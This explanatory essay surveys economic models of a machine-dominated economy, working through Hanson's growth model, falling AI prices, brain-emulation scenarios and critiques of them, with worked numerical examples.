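# The transition from human to machine-dominated economies: economic models and policy choices

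## What the models ask and the economic ideas they use

The economics of machine labour is a branch of growth theory, which explains how total output changes over decades. It studies machine-dominated economies, in which machines and other capital, not human labour, produce most output. Economists in this field assume that firms can buy machine workers (AI systems, robots or computer simulations of human brains) to do jobs people would otherwise do, and that factories can make more of these workers much as they make more trucks. They then work out what happens to output, wages, the ownership of wealth, and the political influence of people whose work nobody needs.

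Most of this reasoning is conditional on very capable AI. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe a 2025 Stanford conference where they asked economists to assume such AI and each work out what it would mean for one area. The limiting case is full automation, in which machines can do every economically valuable task, including physical ones. Many papers call this "AGI" or "transformative AI". Whether and when full automation will arrive is a separate question, and a model can be right about its consequences even if it never arrives.

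### Hammers, hands and robots

A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of labour, capital and technology used. For example, if a workshop with L workers and K hammers makes Y = 2KL/(K + L) tables a day, then 10 workers with 10 hammers make 10 tables a day.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. Here one more worker adds about half a table a day, and so does one more hammer. If employers compete for workers, half a table is also the wage, because an employer who offered less would lose the worker to a rival who could pay more and still profit. Wages then come to 5 tables and the owners of the hammers get the other 5. So the labour share and the capital share, the fractions of total income that go to workers and to owners of capital, are 50% each. (Real economies have been kinder to labour: Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd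 Century*, puts the capital share in the developed world at between 20 and 40% historically.)

If the number of hammers triples to thirty, output rises only to 15 tables, since ten people can't do much with thirty hammers. The wage more than doubles, to 1.125 tables, and the labour share climbs to 75%. The owners get 3.75 tables, down from 5 when they had ten hammers. Hammers and labour are gross complements, so making one more plentiful raises the other's share of income. Trammell uses the same image to argue that when the rich accumulate capital, the inequality this causes has tended to correct itself.

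Now suppose the hammers are replaced by robots that need no one to operate them, and each robot makes half a table a day, as a worker does. Going from 10 robots to 30 doubles output to 20 tables. The wage stays the same and the labour share halves. These robots are gross substitutes for workers, because adding more of them lowers the labour share. In a middle case, the robots compete with workers but are better at some things and worse at others.

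| 10 workers, machines go from 10 to 30 | Formula for Y | Tables a day | Wage, in tables | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hammers | 2KL/(K + L) | 10 → 15 | 0.50 → 1.13 | 50% → 75% |
| Robots unlike workers | ¼(√K + √L)² | 10 → 18.7 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 50% → 37% |
| Robots identical to workers | (K + L)/2 | 10 → 20 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 50% → 25% |

The rows of the table differ in the elasticity of substitution, which is one half in the first, two in the second and infinite in the third. This is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers. Machines and workers are gross complements if the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1. At exactly 1, their shares of income don't change.

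The evidence suggests that capital in the present economy is more like the hammers. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also start from complements, then analyse what happens when machines that substitute for labour arrive. In their simplest version, Y = AK + BL, where A and B measure how productive machines and workers are. Labour's share is then BL/(AK + BL), which approaches zero as K grows. In the workshop, labour's share would be 1% with 990 of the identical robots, but the wage would still be half a table.

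### From Ricardo to Hanson

The English economist David Ricardo believed for years that machinery benefited every class, but he withdrew that opinion as far as workers were concerned in a chapter he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, leaving a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half of them build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After he consumes his usual £2,000, only £5,500 remains to pay wages the following year. His wealth and profit are unchanged, so he has no reason to object, but he has £7,500 less for wages and the workers it used to employ lose their jobs.

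Ricardo did not recommend holding machinery back. He thought that inventions arrive gradually, that cheaper goods make saving easier, and that new savings would in time fund new jobs. He also assumed that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". A second case in the chapter is closer to the modern question. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food he pays fifty of them as wages would yield more if he fed it to horses, so he replaces those fifty men with horses.

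*Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (Samuelson 1988) proved Ricardo's 1821 claim that machinery can hurt wages and reduce output. The proof uses a robot that lasts one period and can do "exactly the work of one man" (quoted in Hoon 2019, *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines*). Samuelson kept Ricardo's assumption that population adjusts until pay returns to the subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of keeping a worker. Rent and interest rise, but the population shrinks and total wages fall by more, so total output falls. The fall in output depends heavily on the population assumption, which fits 1821 much better than a rich country today.

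The Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief, in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), expected the human role in production to shrink as the role of horses in farming did before tractors eliminated it. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) had already warned against taking comfort from productivity figures. If a farmer brings in the same harvest with fewer and fewer horses, the measured productivity of the horses rises sharply until the farmer gets rid of the last one.

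The forecast has not come true for people so far. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that US unemployment passed 10% in 1982 but has mostly stayed well below that since, and that median real wages have not fallen. The essay's history of horses suggests that this record tells us little about how people would fare against machines that can do nearly all their work, because forecasts about horses also failed for a long time while machines could replace only part of what horses did. Canals let one horse pull fifty times the load, and demand for horses held up. Railways wiped out the long-distance coaches but created so much local haulage that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The internal combustion engine could do nearly everything a horse did, and by 1960 the US horse population was 85% below its peak.

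The usual objection to Leontief is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The essay responds with the example of a farm. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up less haulage for each acre it ploughs, so it should plough, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without it. Comparative advantage can therefore determine who should do which job without guaranteeing any minimum pay for it.

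The analogy between workers and horses has limits. People, unlike horses, may own machines. They also "can reason, and in our democratic society they can vote", as Leontief put it. The market for horses didn't vanish either. Trammell and Korinek note that total real spending on horses has fluctuated without approaching zero.

In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson used a standard growth model to study what happens to long-run growth once machines can do every job and firms can keep building them. Samuelson's robot and Leontief's tractor also replace workers, but neither economist asked this question.

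### Which input is scarce

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes this history with three production functions. Before the Industrial Revolution, output was Y = A·F(T, L), where A is technology, T is land, L is labor and F is a production function. Technology barely advanced and the supply of land was fixed, but the population could grow, and it did so until the marginal product of a worker fell to subsistence. Land was therefore the valuable factor, and adding or losing one worker made little difference to output.

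In the industrial economy, output is Y = A·F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. Machines and factories replace land as the input that labour works with, and unlike land, their supply can grow. The population grows more slowly, so labour becomes the bottleneck. On this account, the scarcity of labour relative to capital explains why wages have risen with output, about twentyfold in the advanced countries.

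Korinek models the age of AI as Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M stands for machine workers. Adding M to L means that a machine can replace a person one for one, so society can now reproduce labour as well as capital, and neither land nor labour limits output. Growth speeds up and labour loses its special position. As in the first age, humans compete with something that multiplies. In that age, pay could not stay below what a person needs to live for long, because the population would shrink. Competition from machines instead pushes pay towards the cost of a machine, which may be less than a person needs.

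Korinek expects land, energy and raw materials to gain value relative to anything that factories can copy. He rejects talk of a "post-scarcity" economy because even a cheap good is scarce in the economist's sense while its price is above zero. The first two production functions describe what happened, whereas the plus sign in the third is an assumption about technology that covers physical as well as mental work.

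As of December 2026, AI is much further along in cognitive work than in physical work. AI systems work as agents, alone or in teams, and write most of the code at the leading AI companies. The evaluation group METR reported in November that public models complete, half of the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, mostly in software, up from about an hour in March 2025. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid, the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Most economists who model full automation nonetheless assume that robots are as capable as the software. Korinek explicitly assumes that robots able to do any physical job follow soon after AI masters cognitive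 work, and keeps that order in *Transformative AI*, a 2026 keynote at the Bank of England. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) does not make this assumption. It covers only 2026 to 2030 and lets AI automate only cognitive work. In such an economy, human physical work still complements the work AI does, and results that treat machines as perfect substitutes for human labor don't yet apply.

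### Wages, the labour share and human income

The workshop shows that falling wages, a falling labour share and humans getting poorer need not happen together, though people who worry about automation tend to treat them as one claim.

Wages can hold steady or rise while the labour share falls. With the identical robots, the share halved and the wage did not change. With the robots that differ from workers, the share fell from 50% to 37% while the wage rose by more than a third. Trammell and Korinek find more generally that once machines become gross substitutes for labour, the share plummets under almost any standard assumptions, but wages may rise or fall. Trammell allows that wages "may even be very high" under full automation.

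Wages can also fall while everybody gets richer. Suppose the owners of the workshop with thirty hammers rebuild ten of them as robots that swing hammers exactly as people do. Ten workers and ten robots now share the remaining twenty hammers. Output rises from 15 tables to 20, and the wage falls from 1.125 tables to 0.5. Each worker's income rises from 1.5 tables to 2 if the ten workers own the hammers and robots in equal parts, but falls by more than half if they own nothing.

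Hoon proves that this wage drop occurs more generally. When owners can turn ordinary machines into robots that match workers, the wage falls at once and stays down no matter how much wealth accumulates, because owners keep dividing new capital between the two uses in the same proportion. In the same model, wages trend upward if robots instead make each worker more productive.

Economists disagree about how likely the bad case is. Sachs and Benzell, in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, find that more productive robots raise output for a while but can lower both wages and consumption, so all three claims can hold at once. By contrast, Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) reports a theorem by Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning. Under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology is unlikely to cut the wages of all workers, and it raises the average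 wage if machines and other investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods.

The remaining combinations require no new technology. Suppose the workshop has ten of the robots that differ from workers, and each of the ten households that staff it starts sending three people to work instead of one. The wage falls from 0.50 to 0.39 tables, but the labour share rises to 63%. Each household earns more than before but works three times as much.

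People can also get poorer without any change in wages or the labour share. Suppose the ten workers each own one of the identical robots, so that each has an income of one table a day, half from work and half from the robot. If the robots then pass to foreign investors, or to machines that can hold property, every worker's income halves, while output, wages and the labour share stay the same.

Prices also matter. The number of tables a wage can buy is a poor measure of its value to someone who mainly needs a place to live. Korinek thinks the prices of housing, energy and food may rise relative to those of computers, robots and human labour.

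## Hanson's growth model with machine workers

Hanson wanted a single model in which machines raise wages for a long time and then lower them. Hanson announced a first version in an online message, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), and presented the full model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). The model includes two kinds of machines that get cheaper every year: ordinary computers, which help people work, and machine workers, which replace people.

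### Output, prices and the return on a computer

Output is

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how much each input matters, so 1% more labour raises output by α%. Labour is L = H + U, the number of human workers plus the number of machine workers. The machine workers could include brain emulations, the simulated human brains that some economists have in mind.

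The elasticity of substitution between labour and ordinary computers is exactly 1 here, so more computers raise output and wages in the same proportion. Hanson also makes the exponents add up to less than 1, so with his numbers, doubling every input raises output by only about 71%. He needs diminishing returns for the economy to settle at a steady growth rate. Trammell and Korinek, who rebuild the model in a simpler form, attribute the diminishing returns to the fixed supply of land.

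People either consume output or turn it into new capital and computers:

Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′)

C is consumption, and a prime marks the yearly increase in a stock. P is the price of a computer, which is the same whether it is used as an ordinary computer or a machine worker. The human population and technology grow at fixed rates, and P falls at a fixed rate. All three rates are set outside the model.

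Investors require a yearly return of r. Ordinary capital keeps its value, so a dollar's worth needs to earn only r dollars a year. A computer loses value as new ones get cheaper, so a computer with price P has to earn (r + p)P a year, where p is the rate at which P falls. Hanson assumes P halves every two years, which makes p about 35% a year. If r is 7%, a machine worker that costs $1 million must earn at a rate of about $417,000 a year, or investors would do better to wait for a cheaper one.

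### When machine workers become worth building

Suppose people earn $60,000 a year when the machine costs $1 million. No employer will pay $417,000 for work that a person does for $60,000, so nobody builds machine workers and U is zero. The wage is then αY/H, a fixed fraction of output per person, so it rises at the same rate as output per person. On Hanson's numbers, both rise by 2.8% a year, partly because computers get cheaper.

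Meanwhile the machine's price keeps falling. After about five years it costs $167,000 and has to earn $69,000 a year, the same as the human wage by then. From that point investors build machine workers until the wage equals (r + p)P. At any higher wage, another machine worker would be profitable, and adding it would push the wage down.

With r steady, the wage now falls as fast as P, by half every two years. Output still grows, but the total number of workers, human and machine, grows faster. Hanson, like Korinek, notes that wages could fall below what people need to live. He also points out that whoever pays to build a machine worker must be able to recover the cost from its wages. The builder could own the machine outright, or the machine could be autonomous and pay off a debt.

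### From 4.3% to 45% a year

The growth rate of output, g, is the growth rate of technology, a, plus the growth rates of the inputs, each weighted by its exponent:

g = a + α × (growth of L) + β × (growth of K) + γ × (growth of M)

The marginal product of ordinary capital, βY/K, has to stay equal to r, so K grows exactly as fast as output. The marginal product of ordinary computers, γY/M, falls at the rate p along with their price, so M grows at g + p. Before machine workers, L grows at the rate of the human population, n. Solving for g gives

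g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Once investors build machine workers, the marginal product of labour falls at the rate p too. L therefore grows at g + p, and the formula becomes

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson picks values he considers conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, population growth of 1.5% a year and technology growth of 1%. The first formula gives growth, in percent, of (1 + 0.38 + 0.69)/0.48, or 4.3% a year, so output doubles every 16 years. The second gives (1 + 9.36)/0.23, or 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months. These are continuous rates, so 45% compounds to 57% over a year.

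The numerator grows fivefold because the weight on the falling price of computers rises from 0.02 to 0.27. The denominator halves because extra output can now buy more machine workers, which produce more output. The formula no longer includes human population growth, and the total number of workers more than doubles every year.

The result is very sensitive to the denominator of that fraction. Raising all three exponents by a fifth increases their sum from 0.77 to 0.92, which cuts the denominator from 0.23 to 0.08. When Hanson does this, and slows general technological progress so that growth still starts at about 4.3%, output doubles in less than six months once machine workers arrive. If the exponents added up to 1, as they do in Trammell and Korinek's version without land, there would be no steady growth rate and growth would keep accelerating.

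Hanson expected readers to find a 45% growth rate absurd. In response, he cited his own projection from past growth accelerations, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one to two years. That date has now passed without such a shift.

### Two households over six years

Two hypothetical households each earn $60,000 a year in wages once the economy has settled at 45% growth. One also owns a constant fraction of the economy's capital, which gives it another $10,000 a year to spend after it reinvests enough to maintain that fraction.

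| Year | Wages, either household | Second household's spendable capital income | Second household's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $24,600 | $54,600 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $60,600 | $75,600 |
| 6 | $7,500 | $149,100 | $156,600 |

The first household's income falls below $20,000 early in the fourth year. Without machine workers, its wages would have reached about $71,000 after six years of ordinary growth. The second household also loses at first, because most of its income came from wages, and its income is down 22% after two years. By year six, its income is more than twice what it was at the start.

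To keep a constant fraction of total capital, the second household's capital would have to grow by 45% a year, as fast as the total. If the household spent everything its capital earned, its income from ordinary capital would stay flat, and its fraction of the total would shrink by nearly a third each year. Owning one machine worker and never buying another would help even less, because the machine earns the same wage as a person, and that wage halves every two years.

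Hanson also considers people who choose their own hours and get some satisfaction from working. If they own a constant fraction of the economy, they work steady hours before machine workers arrive and steady but shorter hours once wages become negligible.

### Jobs only people can do, and computers that improve with use

Some customers may want a person to serve them, perhaps for the status. Hanson models these human-intrinsic goods, whose value depends on a human providing them, by lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero. Machines take over the other 0.20. Output then grows by 31% a year and doubles in 27 months instead of 18.

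The effect on wages is much larger. People now receive a steady 5% of output, so once the shift is over their wages rise with output per person and double about every 28 months, instead of halving every 24 months as in the main model. This improvement depends on the 5% share holding steady, which Hanson assumes and does not derive. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, point out that AI systems that own property and spend money may have no preference for human service, which is one reason to doubt the assumption.

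Another variation lets technology improve through experience. General technology rises with all past output, and the price of computers falls with their accumulated use. If α̃ is the exponent on the labour that people still do and γ̃ the exponent on everything computers do, growth is

g = α̃n / (1 − β − φ − γ̃/(1 − ψ))

where φ and ψ measure how quickly experience improves general technology and computers. Hanson sets φ at 0.23 and ψ at 0.89 to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. That value of ψ is steep, since each doubling of experience with computers cuts their price by 46%.

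The denominator starts at only about 0.09, and each hundredth that moves from human labour to machines lowers it by roughly 0.09. Lowering α̃ from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, whereas in the main model the same change cuts it only to 14 years. At 0.24 the denominator turns negative, so no steady growth rate exists and growth accelerates without end. Hanson presents this as a demonstration, then returns to technology that improves at a fixed rate so that readers cannot attribute his results to an unusual growth mechanism.

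### A moving border between human and machine jobs

In the simplest model, computers go from doing no human jobs to being equally good at all of them. Hanson's second version, an early example of what economists now call a task-based model, makes the change gradual. It orders jobs from 0 to 1 by how large an advantage people have over computers. Computers do every job below a border b, and people do the rest. Each job makes the others more valuable, so a computer that takes one person's job still raises the value of other people's work.

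Two conditions determine the wage. It equals what a computer must earn, (r + p)P, multiplied by the human advantage in the job on the border between human and machine work. It is also proportional to (1 − b)Y/H, where 1 − b is the fraction of jobs left to people and Y/H is output per person. If people still do half of all jobs and output per person grows by 2.8% a year, wages rise as long as people lose less than 1.4% of all jobs each year.

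Hanson uses these conditions to show how fast the border could move. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in the job at 0.75 as in the job at 0.25. For computers to go from 25% to 75% of job types, output per person has to rise ninefold relative to what a computer must earn. One factor of three overcomes the larger human advantage, and the other comes from people crowding into a third as many jobs. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, the shift takes about four years, because prices fall to a quarter and output per person rises 2.2-fold in that time.

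Wages fall by about a quarter over those four years, although output per person more than doubles. The 22% growth rate is a high assumption. If output per person grew by only 2.8% a year, the same shift would take about six years and wages would fall by about 60%, because there would be less growth to offset the loss of jobs.

After that, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices if the human advantage over machines has a ceiling, but they can keep rising if the advantage grows without limit, and quickly enough, towards the last jobs on the line.

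A third version of the model separates computer hardware from software, and education from raw labour. Only hardware gets cheaper quickly, while software costs as much as any other capital. The growth equation has the same form, but one term is larger. The findings on wages and the number of machine workers still hold.

### Which assumptions matter

Hanson assumes that new machines are ready instantly and never wear out, but neither assumption affects the 45% growth figure. A computer that wears out, or takes a year to deliver, has to earn more to be worth buying, so investors start building machine workers later. But the amount a computer has to earn still falls at the rate p, and the growth formula depends only on that rate.

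The formula compares two steady states, but the path between them is harder to work out. In Hanson's example of investors' preferences, the interest rate equals the growth rate plus the rate at which people discount the future. With a discount rate of 3%, the interest rate would rise from about 7% to 48%. Investment would rise from about 31% of output to 73%, far above what countries invest today. The higher interest rate would also support wages for a while, since wages equal (r + p)P, but only enough to offset about two years of falling computer prices.

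Depreciation and delays reduce growth more in the related model that Erdil and Besiroglu use. They assume that computer hardware stays at its present price and that doubling all inputs doubles output. They estimate that a machine worker would cost about $15,000, based on the price of computing and an estimate of how much computation a brain does. If people save 20% of output, the economy then grows by 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive growth". This figure ignores depreciation, which they assume is far below 30%. If machine workers wear out at 20% a year and other capital at 5%, the same equations give growth of about 15%. They also calculate that an investment lag of about three years would reduce growth from 30% to about 19%.

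The steady fall in P matters far more to Hanson's result. If ordinary computers keep getting cheaper but machine workers do not, growth is (1 + 0.69)/0.23, or 7.4% a year, and wages are flat. Trammell and Korinek find the same contrast in their version, where wages fall towards zero if technology makes both robots and equipment more productive, but only stagnate if it improves equipment alone. Machine workers that do physical jobs need bodies, and motors and metal may not get cheaper as fast as chips have. Erdil and Besiroglu do not need falling prices because their machine workers are cheap from the start and returns do not diminish.

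### Putting today's AI prices into the formula

Hanson based P on the price of computer hardware, but the price of AI itself can now be measured. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

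A 13-fold yearly fall makes p about 256%. Hanson's second formula then gives (1 + 69.3)/0.23, or about 305% a year. In a year, output would grow 21-fold, the number of workers would grow about 280-fold, and a $60,000 wage would fall to $4,600.

This cannot be a forecast. AI prices have been falling at this pace for years, and with the same p, the first formula, for an economy without machine workers, gives growth of about 14% a year. No large economy has grown nearly that fast in that time. The P in the model is the price of all computers and, later, of complete workers who can do any job. The cost of answering test questions is a small part of either, and Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

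Other ways of measuring AI prices give very different rates. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the list prices of AI models for text and code from January 2025 to July 2026. Individual models' prices fell by only 7% a year, because most of the improvement came from new models that entered at similar prices. After adjusting for capability, p is 51% (95% interval: 11% to 89%), a continuous rate equivalent to prices falling by about 40% over a full year. Zhu did not establish a fall in the price per completed task, but the data for that measure are thin and cannot test Epoch AI's estimate.

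| Measure of the falling price | p, per year | Growth with machine workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List price of the same AI model over time | 7% | 13% |
| Computer hardware, halving every two years | 35% | 45% |
| List prices adjusted for capability | 51% | 64% |
| Cost of a benchmark score two years after AI first reaches it | 155% | 186% |
| Cost of a benchmark score, average | 256% | 305% |

The fourth row reflects Roodman and Bye's further finding that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. This may be because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Hanson's formula applies only if the rate of decline stays constant long enough for the whole economy to adjust.

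That adjustment includes all the ordinary capital in K, which has to grow as fast as output. Builders would have to double the number of factories, power stations and roads in 18 months at 45% annual growth, and in twelve weeks at 305%.

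## Workers that can be copied

Wages fall in Hanson's model because only cost limits the number of machine workers. Ricardo assumed that population adjusts until pay returns to subsistence, as the English economist Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798. This assumption fails in rich countries because parents have had fewer children as they got richer, and a child takes about twenty years to become a worker. Factories can make machine workers faster than that, and rising wealth does not lead them to make fewer.

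### The lawyer who copies herself

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, explains the mechanism with a contract lawyer who has become a brain emulation, or em. Suppose she doesn't care whether more people like her exist. She agrees to be copied if she expects the copy to find life worth living, that is, if she expects its pay to reach some minimum. The copy starts with no money, so a lender pays for its computer and body, and the copy repays the loan out of its fees. Because it remembers law school, it can start work the day it is made.

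As long as contract lawyers earn more than her minimum plus the loan payments, the lawyer and the lender have reason to make another copy. Each copy lowers fees a little, and copying stops only when fees have fallen to that level. Most ems may find copying themselves repugnant, but a few willing ones can fill the profession. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs, although more lawyers are working than ever. In trades that no em knows yet, a lender also has to finance the training, which slows the process at first, but one trained em can then be copied to fill the remaining jobs.

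The same loop can occur across a whole economy. Suppose 100 people produce $10 million a year and each owns 1% of the capital. Output is proportional to √(KL), where K is capital and L is the number of workers, so half of output goes to wages and half to owners of capital. Then machine workers become available that can do any job for $10,000 a year each, including upkeep and loan payments.

| Stage | Workers | Output | Wage | Output per worker | Income of each person |
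| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No machine workers | 100 | $10m | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Copying until the wage is $10,000 | 2,500 | $50m | $10,000 | $20,000 | $260,000 |
| Capital quadruples | 10,000 | $200m | $10,000 | $20,000 | $1,010,000 |
| A machine worker's cost halves | 40,000 | $400m | $5,000 | $10,000 | $2,005,000 |

At the second stage, total income is five times what it was, but there are 25 times as many workers, so income per worker has fallen by four fifths. At the third stage, extra capital does not change the wage, as in Hoon's model. If a robot costs one unit of output, the wage in that model is r + δ, the interest rate plus the rate at which the robot wears out.

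The last column shows income before saving and leaves out the loan payments, which would make any humans who lent the money even richer. The income of someone who owned no capital would fall from $50,000 to $5,000.

### Selection, and the full scenario

Ems differ in the lowest pay they will accept. Lenders look for capable people who will accept low pay, because they are the most likely to repay, so each round of copying shifts the population towards people who value being alive even when life is hard. Hanson therefore expects pay to fall below what most people would accept today, towards subsistence. Human evolution is too slow to have this effect in an economy that keeps changing, but copying is fast enough.

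He doesn't expect ems to end up as poor as possible, because competition removes only the spending that doesn't pay for itself. A lineage that makes copies for their own sake will be numerous for a while, but it will lose out to one that invests in skills and rests as much as its productivity requires.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an entire society of such workers. Most ems are copies of the few hundred most productive humans. They live in a few dense cities, work mostly in virtual reality, and typically run at about a thousand times human speed. The economy doubles every month or so. The era may last only a year or two, but a typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years.

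Many copies exist only briefly. An em plumber might remember working two hours a day for twenty years, although every day a thousand copies of him each did a two-hour job and only one continued to the next day. About 99% of the time that he and his copies live through is therefore work. Hanson predicts that the copies that don't continue will regard their ending much as people regard a party they were too drunk to remember, because ems who mind it more will get less work.

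In Hanson's scenario, humans can't compete with workers that can be copied, so they all retire at once. They start out owning all the capital, so as a group they get rich very quickly. Hanson says that people who own nothing but their ability to work will starve unless they have arranged insurance or somebody shares with them.

Much of the economics here doesn't require emulations. Pay will be low if anyone can make a worker and sell its labour. Hanson argues in his Overcoming Bias post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that fast growth requires only that factories make substitutes for nearly all human workers. Factories can already double physical capital within weeks or months, but there is little point in doing so without people to use it.

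The monthly doubling time is also based on a historical pattern. Hanson estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The doubling time therefore fell by a factor of 250 and then by a factor of about 67. Going from 15 years to one month would be a fall by a factor of 180, but two earlier falls are limited evidence for predicting a third.

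The estimate of a few hundred originals rests partly on economic reasoning. Copying lets every employer hire the best candidate, but the number of originals depends on how much variety employers want. Hanson thinks they want little, since a dozen or so producers dominate most industries. His predictions about em marriage, religion and social class are guesses about how human minds would behave in a very strange setting. They also assume that an em can be copied, erased or run at a different speed, but not edited.

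### Objections and replies

The obvious problem with Hanson's scenario is that AI has come from machine learning, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson assumed that AI would be hard to build. In his talk he reports asking researchers with at least 20 years in the field how far it had come in that time. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability, which would put the goal two to four centuries off. That estimate now looks much too long. Investors have also put far more money into generative AI than the EU put into brain modelling. World Finance's *The race to build a mind* contrasts the €1 billion that the EU awarded for a ten-year project to model the brain with the $56 billion invested in generative AI in 2024 alone.

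Hanson was still presenting the em scenario in 2026, in a talk also called *The Age of EM*, but he doesn't insist on it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expects an economy dominated by AI, perhaps as emulations but "perhaps also in more alien forms". The arguments about wages and growth would still apply to such an economy, but most of the book would not, because its detail depends on the workers having human minds. If cheaper software can do a job, nobody will lend an em the money to do it, and Hanson says such software could eventually put ems out of work.

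Another objection is that copies might refuse to work, or bargain together. An em that refuses can't pay for its hardware, and another takes its place. Bargaining is harder to dismiss. Hanson concedes in a footnote to the 1994 essay that wages fall only if there are too many willing ems for them to conspire. Copies of the same person may be unusually good at conspiring, and he expects some families of copies to decide centrally how many to make, to keep their price up. But if one family is 20% better at a job than any other, it can charge only about 20% more before employers switch, so pay in that trade still depends on what the next-best family will accept.

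The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, expects no bargaining. On Econlib (2016), he argued that employers would copy the most robot-like people they could find, so ems would differ only modestly from other AI. A month later, again on Econlib (2016), he wrote that an owner could control ems by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives, seeing what they can achieve, and then punishing every other copy that achieves less.

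Hanson studied the economics of slavery before replying in *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias. He found that threats of pain worked in mines and on plantations but work badly in jobs that need judgement or initiative, and that owners of skilled slaves often let them keep part of their earnings. Debt can give lenders most of what a slave owner wants. The first scans would also destroy the brain, so early ems would be volunteers, and few people would volunteer for slavery.

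Caplan checked 23 claims from Hanson's book and judged it 80% wrong. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* puts the figure at 63% and attributes half of the disagreements to Caplan's view that ems would be literally robot-like. Hanson has the better evidence on what makes people productive, though it all comes from people whom no employer could copy, test and discard. The dispute over whether ems would be robot-like matters less for wages than it seems to, because at subsistence pay a free em earns roughly what an enslaved one costs to keep. It matters more for wealth, because Caplan's ems own nothing and humans keep everything, whereas Hanson expects the human share to shrink slowly.

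Caplan also called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim", since zoning, other regulation or scarce resources could each prevent it. Hanson answers in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have made the same objection before farming or industry, and that the first city or nation to clear these obstacles might dominate the world. His reply gives a reason to expect somebody to try, but little evidence of how much faster growth would be if they succeeded.

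Hanson largely agrees with the critics about limits on copying itself. If governments strictly controlled the number of ems, each em would earn a high wage. But the control would have to be global, and somebody would have to check what every computer was running, which he calls "possible, but dangerous". A ban in one country would only move the copying elsewhere. A basic income for ems would also need population control, because otherwise new copies would soon exhaust the fund.

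### What competition might remove

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the danger is that this selection could eliminate traits people value, and even consciousness itself. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) suggests that art, humour, play and love may have spread partly because they were hard-to-fake signals of a person's quality. If employers could inspect a mind directly, those signals would be a waste of time, and minds that did nothing but work would outcompete the rest. Workers might also replace parts of their own minds with standard modules bought from others, until no conscious person was left. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes the possible result as a society of economic miracles with nobody there to benefit, "a Disneyland without children". The 2004 paper concludes that only a single authority able to set rules for the whole world could reliably prevent this.

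Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, raised a similar worry in *Book Review* (2016) on Slate Star Codex. He expects employers to use stimulants and changes to the brain to remove sexual desire and any thought unrelated to the task. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that much of what looks like waste is useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices problems, and love helps people form and keep relationships. He adds that the people we most admire tend to be workaholics, and few of us think their lives worthless.

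That is persuasive for the early years, when nobody can edit an em, but Hanson offers no assurance about later years. A commenter on his post pointed out that slightly improving one em would be enough, because its copies could then take over an industry. A change that saved 10% of an em's processing power would be worth a lot of money. Hanson's argument about spending that doesn't pay for itself supports a similar conclusion to Bostrom's. They differ mainly over how much of a human mind would earn enough to cover the expense of running it.

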